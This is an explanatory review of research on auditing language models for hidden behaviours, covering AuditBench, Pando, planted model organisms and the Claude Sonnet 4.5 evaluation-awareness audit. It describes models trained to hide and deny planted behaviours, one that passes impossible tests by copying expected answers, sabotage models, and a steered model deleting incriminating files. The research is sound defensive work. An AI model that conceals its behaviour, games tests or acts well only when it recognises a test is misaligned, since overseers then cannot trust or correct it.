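Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a much larger set of models, to make that comparison possible. They chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model gives uniformly positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another writes code that passes impossible tests by copying the expected answers into the program.

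The team planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways:

- **Conversations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, had displayed the behaviour. At test time, the team told the model that it was PRISM-4.

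Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. In the first release of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents admitted it on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on 9%. The team therefore trained every model further to stop admitting it, using a weaker and a stronger method. The stronger method cut admissions to about 2% or less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gives 56 models, in four groups of 14.

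The team later found a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training that had taught some models to write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The figures below come from the corrected version and differ slightly from those in the original announcement.

### The investigator agent and its tools

The auditor in AuditBench is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target model and set the instructions that precede a conversation. In every configuration except the baseline, it also has one other tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model compares the list with the true description, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool,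 so a tool's overall score is an average over 896 runs.

Some of the extra black-box tools change how the agent samples text from the target. The agent can have the target continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or continue a reply that the agent has started. Each also has an automated version, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The last black-box tool supplies transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in many standard scenarios.

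The white-box tools use the target's activations:

- **Steering.** The agent sees a normal reply and a steered one. One version uses a direction meant to make the model more honest, and the other uses a direction associated with admissions.
- **Sparse autoencoder.** The agent gets descriptions of the most active latents on 50 fixed prompts, after a filter has removed those that seem incoherent or merely grammatical.
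- **Logit lens.** The agent sees the tokens that the logit lens lists for activations from an intermediate layer.
- **Activation oracle.** A language model trained to answer questions about activations describes what it finds in the target's activations on the same 50 prompts.

### What the tools added

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours like flattery, which show up in ordinary replies.

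| Tool added to chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, automated | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of a reply, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without automation | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool worked mainly on models trained on documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Since the four groups are the same size, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 is likely to produce similar text when asked to continue a passage, so much of the tool's success may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours.

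White-box tools helped only on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. The agent's success rate there averaged 46.9% across the five tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, the difference was less than one percentage point. After the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 points on models trained on documents and 3.8 points on those trained on conversations. In this last group, no tool of any kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

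These averages combine tools with very different results. Steering towards honesty was 11 points below chat alone even on the easiest group, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51% there. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the most useful, but each beat chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours, and a tool with no effect should beat it on about half by chance. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any group.

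The sparse autoencoder did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the version in the easiest group, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, which listed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two automated black-box tools. This model was one of 12 that the team had used to tune its tools. Six of the 14 models in the easiest group were among those 12, so part of the white-box gain may come from tuning. Tuning alone doesn't guarantee a gain, however, since the other six of the 12 were trained on conversations, and white-box tools barely helped with models trained that way.

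The comparison between white-box and black-box tools also reflects differences in their inputs. Black-box tools beat chat only when another model generated large numbers of inputs for them. The autoencoder, logit lens and oracle had no such source of inputs, and the agent could not choose the text they ran on. One behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic. It may leave no trace in activations from 50 generic prompts, and no white-box tool helped with it.

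### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran each tool on fixed prompts, and a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

One reason is that agents don't use good tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the target continue raw text, the agent never did. The agent with the ordinary version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed in models trained on documents. Agents could also supply the start of the target's reply, but they wasted this option by choosing words the target would probably have used anyway.

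Noisy tools can also distract an agent from methods that would have worked. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it identified models that care strongly about animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many messages of their own, and half of these agents used those messages to pursue hypotheses taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty caused a similar problem, because it often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

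Finally, recognizing evidence is easier than working out what it indicates. For the model that copies expected answers into its programs, the autoencoder's output included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knows about the copying can see that this latent is relevant, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested whether the model was cheating.

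The last reason also suggests that some of the gap between a tool and an agent may come from how the team measured it. Their judge was told the planted behaviour before it assessed each output, so it could pick out a clue that would mean little to anyone without that information. A second test removed this advantage by having a language model guess the behaviour from the tool's output alone. Researchers who look through lists of latents and find them meaningful have the same advantage as the judge if they already know what the model does.

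### Ten guesses and a small agent

Counting an audit as successful if any one of ten guesses is correct is generous. If each guess had an independent 5% chance of matching, a list of ten would succeed 40% of the time. Real guesses aren't independent, but an experienced auditor might list several of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and agreeing with users too readily, for any language model. Running the agent on the original Llama model and scoring its guesses against all 14 descriptions would show how often they match when no behaviour has been planted. The same rule applies to every tool, so it affects the absolute success rates more than the comparison between tools. It could still hide a tool's contribution if the tool mainly helps an auditor choose between plausible hypotheses.

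The score also ignores the nine wrong guesses, although a real auditor who reported nine false problems would cause a lot of unnecessary work. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) checked for false alarms in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. That result is reassuring, but the test was easier than AuditBench because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

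A more capable agent might close some of the tool-to-agent gap, because two of the three reasons for it concern the agent's judgement. The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave much stronger models interpretability tools and asked them to predict how changing a prompt would affect a target model's behaviour. The behaviours had arisen naturally.

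For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose inputs were named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The predictor saw the original conversation and estimated the probability that such an edit would matter. It could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. None of these tools made the predictions better than reading the conversation alone, whether the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

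The tools changed the predictors' answers, but the helpful and misleading changes cancelled out. Their output usually included both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal relation explicit in 0.6% of cases. A stronger agent can't recover information that the tool never supplied, although it may be better at guessing from hints.

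This doesn't show how a stronger agent would do on AuditBench. The predictors already knew which behaviour to consider, so the tools couldn't help discover it. The researchers also excluded steering, because a predictor that could intervene on the model might come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

### Newer tools

So far, better tools have been shown to change the results more than better agents have. *AuditBench*'s worst tool was steering towards honesty. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rebuilt version that uses new examples to find the direction and applies it differently. On the two groups of models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in about 83–91% of runs with the new version, compared with 35–39% with the original and 42–44% without steering. The new version did about as well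 as the best black-box tool on these groups. The paper covers only these two groups, where other tools also did best, and nobody appears to have repeated the result independently. If the result holds up, honesty steering scored low in *AuditBench* because of how it was implemented, and the scores for sparse autoencoders could also depend on their implementation.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes each model describe its own behaviour. When they attached it to AuditBench's models, which were not used in the training, the investigator agent succeeded in 59% of runs. The next best tool reached 53% and the best white-box tool 44%, although these figures predate the correction to the benchmark. The adapter requires access to the model's weights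 but doesn't explain what the model computes, so its success is little evidence for methods that try to explain activations.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 game. With the adapter, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 planted habits, compared with two without it. The answers never revealed the objective behind those habits, which was to get high scores from reward models. An auditor could therefore identify many of a model's habits and still miss its objective.

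Natural-language autoencoders did better on that objective. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, gave them to agents auditing a model from the 2025 game. The agents identified the root cause more often than baselines did and, unlike earlier agents, could do so without access to the training data that had caused the problem. The same kind of tool gave no benefit in the prediction experiment on natural behaviours, so the planted model may have been unusually easy to interpret.

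### Planted behaviours as stand-ins for natural ones

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than behaviours that emerge gradually from a model's whole training. They are trained in with thousands of examples about one unusual habit, and such narrow training can leave a conspicuous mark. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that researchers could isolate planted behaviours by comparing a model's weights before and after training and keeping only the largest component of the difference. A behaviour that emerged gradually might have no such component, and an auditor may have no earlier version of the model to compare with.

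Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless habits in two small models with about a billion parameters each: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods. They adjusted these until different versions of a model showed the habit about equally often, because a habit that appears more often is easier to find with any auditing tool.

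Even after matching, the success of activation oracles, steering and the logit lens varied greatly between versions. No training method was consistently the easiest to audit across habits, tools and models. But the most realistic method, which rewrote part of the model's original training data instead of adding a separate stage at the end, often produced the models that were hardest to audit. When the team trained a second model to imitate the first model's answers, the habit was usually much harder to find in the second. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main comparison.

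Training can also cause unintended damage. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in a medical question-answering model, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. They audited 163 versions that all showed their planted bias adequately. Among models with a racial bias, the tools revealed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, the tools revealed less in those that had kept more of their general conversational ability. The side effects of training therefore seem to affect what tools can find, but not always in the same direction. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering made the auditor worse at finding age bias.

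They criticize earlier work, including *AuditBench*, for checking only that the target behaviour was present. The current version of *AuditBench* also tests how well three of the corrected models follow instructions. These models retained about 95% of the original model's performance, although they sometimes wandered off topic or invented facts about themselves.

Sometimes it may be unclear whether a model shows its planted behaviour at all. AuditBench includes a second set of models, based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested their own auditing method on seven of these. They selected models by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, using criteria fixed in advance. If some models failed those criteria, an auditor who found nothing in them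 might have been right that there was little to find. AuditBench's main results use the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviours more than the original model did in the benchmark's own tests.

If narrow training makes behaviours easier to read, white-box tools should do worse on natural ones than they did on AuditBench, where they already helped little. However, concealment training could have the opposite effect, because white-box tools have more opportunity to help when a model has learned to deny a behaviour than when its answers reveal it. A naturally deceptive model might be more like AuditBench's models in this respect than like Gemma misreading a function, but the benchmark can't show whether its behaviour would be as easy to read from its internals.

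## Pando: predicting decisions when a model's explanation is missing or false

An auditor does not need to look inside a model that will describe its hidden behaviour when asked, but tests of white-box tools can fail to account for this. Suppose a model approves loans only for people in one city, and an agent with a steering tool discovers the rule because the steered model mentions it. If a well-chosen question would have led the model to reveal the same rule, the discovery is not evidence that the agent needed access to the model's internals. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

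A similar problem affects tools that describe activations in words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks used to evaluate these tools, the descriptions seem to add nothing beyond what the describing model could infer from the target model's input alone.

AuditBench's concealment training makes models less likely to confess, but its agents could question the target freely, and its tools ran on different inputs. Pando controls how each model learns to describe itself and gives every agent the same few cases.

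### Hidden rules in 720 models

Zhong and colleagues finetuned the instruction-following version of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions in three scenarios: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each case has ten fields, all stated in the text. For a car, five fields have two possible values (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price).

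Every model follows its own randomly generated decision tree. A decision tree checks one field at a time, and each result determines the next check, until it reaches a yes or a no. A tree of depth $d$, where $d$ ranges from one to four, uses $d$ of the ten fields, and every path through it checks all $d$.

The models also differ in what they learned to say about their decisions:

- **No explanation.** The model trained only on cases and decisions.
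- **Truthful explanation.** After each decision, the training text gave a short reason that named the right fields.
- **False explanation.** The decision was still correct, but the reason came from a second tree that used none of the same fields.

The team trained 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth and explanation, for a total of 720. It trained each one on 100,000 examples written in about 1,000 sentence patterns, and kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new cases.

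In the test, an agent sees a model's decisions on ten random cases and predicts its decisions on about 90 others. It may also get the output of one tool run on the same ten cases. GPT-5.1 uses this information to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to the remaining cases. The main black-box alternative to a tool is to ask the model for a reason, by prompting it with its decision followed by "because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

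### One tree by hand

In an invented tree of depth two, the model buys a used car if it costs $50,000 or less and a new car only if it costs more than $50,000. Suppose the agent has seen four cases. This example ignores seven of the fields.

| Condition | Price | Miles per gallon | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | $30,000 | 45 | Yes |
| Used | $80,000 | 20 | No |
| New | $75,000 | 50 | Yes |
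| New | $40,000 | 25 | No |

The rule "buy if the car does more than 35 miles per gallon" fits all four cases and is simpler than the true one. GPT-5.1 is instructed to use Occam's razor, so it would probably choose this rule. But fuel economy doesn't affect this model's decisions, so the rule would be right on only half of the new cases. With ten cases, a single irrelevant field will rarely fit by accident, but a combination of two or three still might.

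A tool that identified condition and price as the relevant fields would eliminate the fuel economy rule. The agent would then have to estimate the price thresholds. If it put each one halfway between the cases it had seen, it would choose $55,000 for used cars and $57,500 for new ones. With prices spread evenly between $5,000 and $100,000, as in Pando, it would be right about 93% of the time.

Asking the model for a reason could help just as much. For the first car, a truthful model might continue "because the condition is used and the price is below $50,000". A model trained on false explanations might cite the leather interior and the horsepower, and an agent that relied on this explanation would look for a rule in the wrong fields.

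### The most a white-box signal can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the visible cases with their decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees the new case. Then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

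The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already knows $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats, and learning the result of a fair coin toss provides 0.693 nats. A tool that provides 0.005 nats can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.005/2} = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points.

The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more probable answer. A tool can therefore raise the predictor's accuracy by at most the average change it makes to the probability of "yes". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits that change in terms of the information the tool provides.

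A tool can come very close to the limit. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely without the tool, and the tool raises the probability of "yes" to 0.55 half the time and lowers it to 0.45 otherwise. Accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, and the mutual information is about 0.005 nats, which puts the limit at just over 5 points. A tool can also supply information without improving accuracy. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.9 without the tool, and the tool moves it to 0.8 or 1.0 equally often. The mutual information is 0.075 nats and the limit is 19 points, but accuracy stays at 90% because "yes" is the best prediction in every case.

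When the explanation and the visible cases already determine the decision, the mutual information is zero and no tool can help an ideal predictor. But real agents such as GPT-5.1 are not ideal, so a tool could still help by pointing out a pattern the agent had overlooked in the ten cases, even if the tool added no new information in the formula's sense.

### Accuracy with each tool

Two of the tools use gradients, like the simplest saliency maps for image classifiers. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let $\mathbf{e}_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ at the model's input. The importance of the token is

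$$s_t = \left\| \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t} \right\|_2$$

which is large if a slight change to the token's vector would shift the decision a lot. Adding up the scores of a field's tokens gives the importance of the field. Relevance patching, or RelP, does the same with modified rules for passing the calculation backwards through the network.

The other tools describe the model's intermediate activations. One is the logit lens, applied at every layer. A related tool lists the tokens whose vectors are most similar to the activation. The sparse autoencoder tool uses Gemma Scope and describes the latents that, judging by their gradients, most affect the decision. Circuit tracing produces a graph of how latent-like units influence one another and the output.

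The table gives the percentage of new cases that agents predicted correctly, averaged over the three scenarios and four depths.

| Added to the ten cases | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
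| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Voting by decision trees, without GPT | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

With truthful models, asking for a reason worked better than any white-box tool. With models that gave false explanations, agents that asked did slightly worse than agents that used only the cases. They also named fields from the false rule more often than chance, so the explanation training worked as intended. But the agents with white-box tools did not also get the model's explanation, so the results for truthful models can't show whether adding RelP to a truthful explanation would have helped.

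When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient methods added between 2.6 and 4.7 points. None of the other white-box tools added more than half a point in any column, and circuit tracing lost about 2 points in two of them. The team tried several other ways of selecting latents in two of the scenarios and got similar results.

The gains from the gradient methods are small and could be partly due to chance. The 90% intervals for the ordinary gradient overlap those for the cases alone in all three columns, although RelP's overlap in only one. The intervals are wide partly because some trees are much harder than others. Since every agent faced the same trees, the intervals probably overstate the uncertainty in the differences between agents. Both gradient methods also showed gains in the car scenario in all nine combinations of explanation and text format.

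RelP helped most when agents had little other information. When models' explanations were missing or false and only three cases were visible, agents given RelP scored about 10 points higher than agents given only the cases. RelP's lead was 2.2 points at depth one, where nearly every agent did well, and about 6.5 at depths two and three. It fell to 3.6 at depth four, where no agent did much better than the 59% achieved by copying the decision on the most similar visible case.

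The program in the last row of the table generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten cases, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It has no access to the model's internals, yet under false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP's 78.7%. It had one advantage, since its designers knew that the rules were trees and the prompt for GPT-5.1 didn't mention this. Even so, its score indicates that GPT-5.1 had not used all the information in the ten cases. Some of the gain from gradients could therefore have come from helping GPT-5.1 analyze those cases, not from information available only inside the model.

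Accuracy also depends on guessing thresholds, which can't be read from the gradient scores, so the team checked which fields each agent's rule mentioned. For models without explanations, the agents with RelP had an F1 of 78%, compared with 62% for agents with the cases alone and 68% for the voting trees. RelP's lead over the cases alone was widest at depths three and four, at about 23 points. At depth four, 81% of the fields named with RelP were relevant, compared with 50% without it. RelP seems to supply information about the relevant fields that is hard to get from ten cases, but knowing the fields is often not enough to predict the decisions.

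### Signals about the content and signals about the decision

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score each of the five two-valued fields in the car scenario, across 80 models. The logit lens score was how strongly the activations favoured the field's name. The autoencoder score was the total activity of the latents whose descriptions mentioned the field.

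They then asked why the scores varied. For example, one model might decide by condition and another by brand. If a tool scores condition at 10 and brand at 2 for both models, which field is being scored explains all the variation, and nobody could use the tool to tell the models apart. If it scores condition at 10 and brand at 2 for the first model and the reverse for the second, the variation depends entirely on whether the field is in the model's rule.

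The analysis first measures how much of the variance the field's identity explains. It then adds the field's value, such as "used" or "new", and finally whether the field is in the rule.

| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder, most active latents | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
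| Autoencoder, latents distinctive of the text | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, latents ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the model's decision, while most of the other tools mainly track the content of the input. An autoencoder's features may correctly show that the text mentions a car's condition, but they will show this whether or not condition affects the model's decision. The team also tested whether the scores could separate fields in the rule from the others. Across all ten fields, the average AUROC was 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for the ordinary gradient, and about 0.50, which is chance, for the logit lens and all the autoencoder versions.

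The tools' output for one model shows the difference. The model's rule was to buy the car if it was used. For a used BMW, RelP gave condition the highest score, 7.9, but price scored 6.8. The gradient-ranked latents had descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". When the team kept only latents whose descriptions matched words from the scenario, the list included one for an item's condition, but also others for BMWs, car safety and model years, with nothing to indicate that condition was the field that mattered.

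The analysis is stronger evidence about descriptions of latents than about the latents themselves. A latent that responded only when condition affected the decision would add nothing to the score if its description did not mention condition. The descriptions of the gradient-ranked latents almost never mentioned any of the fields, which alone would put their AUROC near 0.50. The team suggests that latents may not divide up the gradient well, but poor descriptions would produce the same result.

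### Limits of the test

Zhong and colleagues argue that the failures should worry auditors because real audits are harder than Pando. Other researchers made the same argument about artificial activations, and it has the same weakness here. Pando is easier than a real audit in most ways, but it may not be easier for an autoencoder. Gemma Scope's dictionaries come from Google's original models, which had never learned Pando's rules, and an arbitrary rule about car prices may not correspond to any concept in them. A naturally occurring bias might be closer to a concept the original model already represented.

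The team did not retrain the autoencoders, partly because of the cost and partly because they worried that training on the finetuned models' data would in effect reveal extra cases. The results therefore apply to ready-made autoencoders, which many auditors would use. Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap to a dense probe by training an autoencoder further on chats, so better-matched autoencoders might do better here too.

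Other evidence suggests that tools that read activations can detect a model's decisions. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied small language models finetuned to classify text, for example as spam or as positive in tone. Using a method related to the logit lens, they recorded which vocabulary words the activations favoured, then built simple rules from the most informative ones. On average over six yes-or-no tasks, rules using one word reproduced 76.7% of a classifier's decisions, and rules using 16 words reproduced 88.8%. Always guessing the more common answer would have matched 50–57%. The approach also worked with the ordinary logit lens and with autoencoders trained for the task.

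The two studies are compatible. Gao and colleagues chose their words by comparing them with the classifier's decisions on a whole training set, rather than with only ten decisions. In their tasks, what the model represents is also closely tied to its decision, since a model that represents a review as "bad" has nearly classified it as negative. In Pando, an auditor who finds that the model represents a car as used learns nothing about the decision without also knowing the rule.

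Pando's training method may also have put some interpretability methods at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues, who planted biases in medical models, retrained 80 of Pando's car models with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The original models had kept only 86% of the base model's score for chat quality. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that gave no reason when asked for one. This damage makes asking a model for its reasons a weaker baseline. Among the retrained models, the logit lens improved most at recovering rules in those whose general knowledge and chat quality had improved most.

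An experiment by Zhong and colleagues fits this pattern, although they draw a different conclusion. They mixed general text into the training data and report that this did not help the non-gradient tools. But when the general text came from the web, agents with the logit lens scored 82.8%, compared with 78.4% for agents with the cases alone. That lead is about as large as RelP's in the main results, but the comparison used only 60 models and left out depth four, so the lead could be due to chance.

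The gains for gradients may be just as hard to transfer to other settings. In a recap on the forum LessWrong, one of *Pando*'s authors trusts the negative results more than the positive ones, because each field in the benchmark corresponds to particular words. Adding up the gradient over "$30,000" gives the importance of price. If a model decided by how desperate a customer sounds, the evidence could be spread over the whole message, with no list of ten fields to rank. The models are also small, and nobody has shown that the ranking of tools holds for much larger ones or for rules with more conditions.

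The main comparison gives each agent one tool, and the tools present their results very differently. RelP's output includes a ranking of ten fields, with a note that a high score suggests the field is in the rule. The basic autoencoder output is about 20 latents for each of 26 layers. The comparison also leaves out activation oracles and steering, which were the most useful white-box tools in AuditBench.

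Zhong and colleagues tested combinations of methods by having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, try to build a better auditor. Over about 25 hours it tried 78 versions, including some that used autoencoders, attention weights and the logit lens. The final version combined RelP with the model's own explanation, an instruction for GPT-5.1 to check its rule against every case, and a list of simple candidate rules. It scored 82.7% on the car scenario, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone, and it beat RelP by 1.4 points on the other scenarios and 0.8 points on models with false explanations. The candidate rules came from searching the ten visible cases for thresholds on the fields that RelP ranked highest, so part of this small improvement may have come from better use of the black-box data.

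## Discovery in models with no planted behaviour

Pando's agents are told to look for a rule about ten listed fields, and a linear probe needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to detect. Someone checking a new model before release may have neither that guidance nor labelled examples. People can't label examples of a problem they haven't thought of, so they can't train a supervised probe that might outperform an unsupervised method.

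*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, while accepting that they may be worse than simpler methods for acting on known concepts. The paper distinguishes probing and steering, where the researcher names a concept such as "harmful intent" and uses the method to find it, from discovery, where the concept is the output. For example, an auditor might learn that a model's decisions depend on something nobody had suspected. According to the paper, the negative results all come from tasks with known concepts, so they shouldn't discourage anyone from using autoencoders for discovery.

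The distinction is sound, but discovery still needs a baseline. People also notice unexpected things by reading a model's answers or a simple classifier's most confident mistakes. For example, the most confident mistakes of a logistic regression classifier revealed the same errors in a grammar dataset as an autoencoder did. An autoencoder is useful for discovery only if it helps people notice more, or notice things sooner, than they would without it.

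### Hypotheses about collections of text

Social scientists have begun to use autoencoders to generate hypotheses about documents. Suppose a researcher has thousands of news headlines, knows how often people clicked on each, and wants to know why some got more clicks than others. Each autoencoder latent is a candidate concept. The researcher checks which latents are more active on the popular headlines, and the descriptions of those latents become hypotheses.

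*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes a framework that combines this step with formal tests of many hypotheses at once. With a dictionary of 16,000 latents and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 800 latents would seem to affect clicks even if none did. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about three in a million.

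The framework's autoencoder is trained on an outside corpus, so the list of candidates exists before anyone looks at the data under study. A language model that generates explanations from the headlines has already used that data, so the researcher needs new headlines to test them.

Even if a latent passes the test, its description may be wrong. The "living room" latent that was inactive on French text would mislead anyone who used it to study advertisements in several languages. It is safer to have people label new headlines using only the description, then check whether their labels predict clicks.

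### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the safety tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model, including, for the first time, tests based on the model's internals. Many of the behavioural tests put the model in an invented situation where it could do harm, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. If the model recognizes the situation as a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

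The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then ran an early version and the final version on the same texts and listed the latents whose average activity had risen most. These included latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and writing about AI safety on the misalignment tests. Activity barely changed on ordinary documents. For one set of tests, synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so these latents could not have been responding to the model's remarks about being tested.

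Nobody had to specify "fake content" in advance, but the researchers still chose which latents to pursue. The four latents above fill ten of the 40 places in the top-ten lists for four sets of misalignment tests. Many of the other places went to latents for things like colons in data files and fragments of words. A latent for sexual roleplay appeared in three of the four lists and the one for fictional content in only one, yet the researchers steered with the fictional-content latent and not the roleplay one. They had also replaced the automatic labels of all four chosen latents with their own. None of these labels mentions a test, so the link to recognizing a test was an interpretation that needed checking.

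To check this, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions and observed its behaviour. Ten were the directions of latents, including the four above. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

| Test | Model says it is a test, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered | Harmful actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
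|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and for some directions it also led to harmful actions. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength as the other latents. These reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and led to no harmful actions, so steering strength alone does not explain the results.

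The random-vector control leaves some doubts. The researchers tuned the steering strengths to make the effects as large as possible without making the output incoherent, and the contrastive vectors had different lengths from the random ones. One harmful action in 100 could also be due to chance. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions might carry information about ethical behaviour as well as about tests, although the prompts and labels don't suggest it. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any of the deliberation that usually precedes such an action.

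Simpler methods revealed much of the same picture. The model's own answers mentioned tests more and more often as training went on. The researchers also used logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the differences between two models' scores for the next token, called logits:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{new}} - \text{logits}_{\text{old}})$$

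If the old model gives a token a score of 1 and the new model gives it 2, then $\alpha = 1$ raises the score to 3. When the researchers amplified the differences between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the output became blunter and mentioned tests more often and earlier, sometimes in scenarios where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned them. This method doesn't require a dictionary of latents or a concept chosen in advance, so it is a fair baseline for discovery with an autoencoder.

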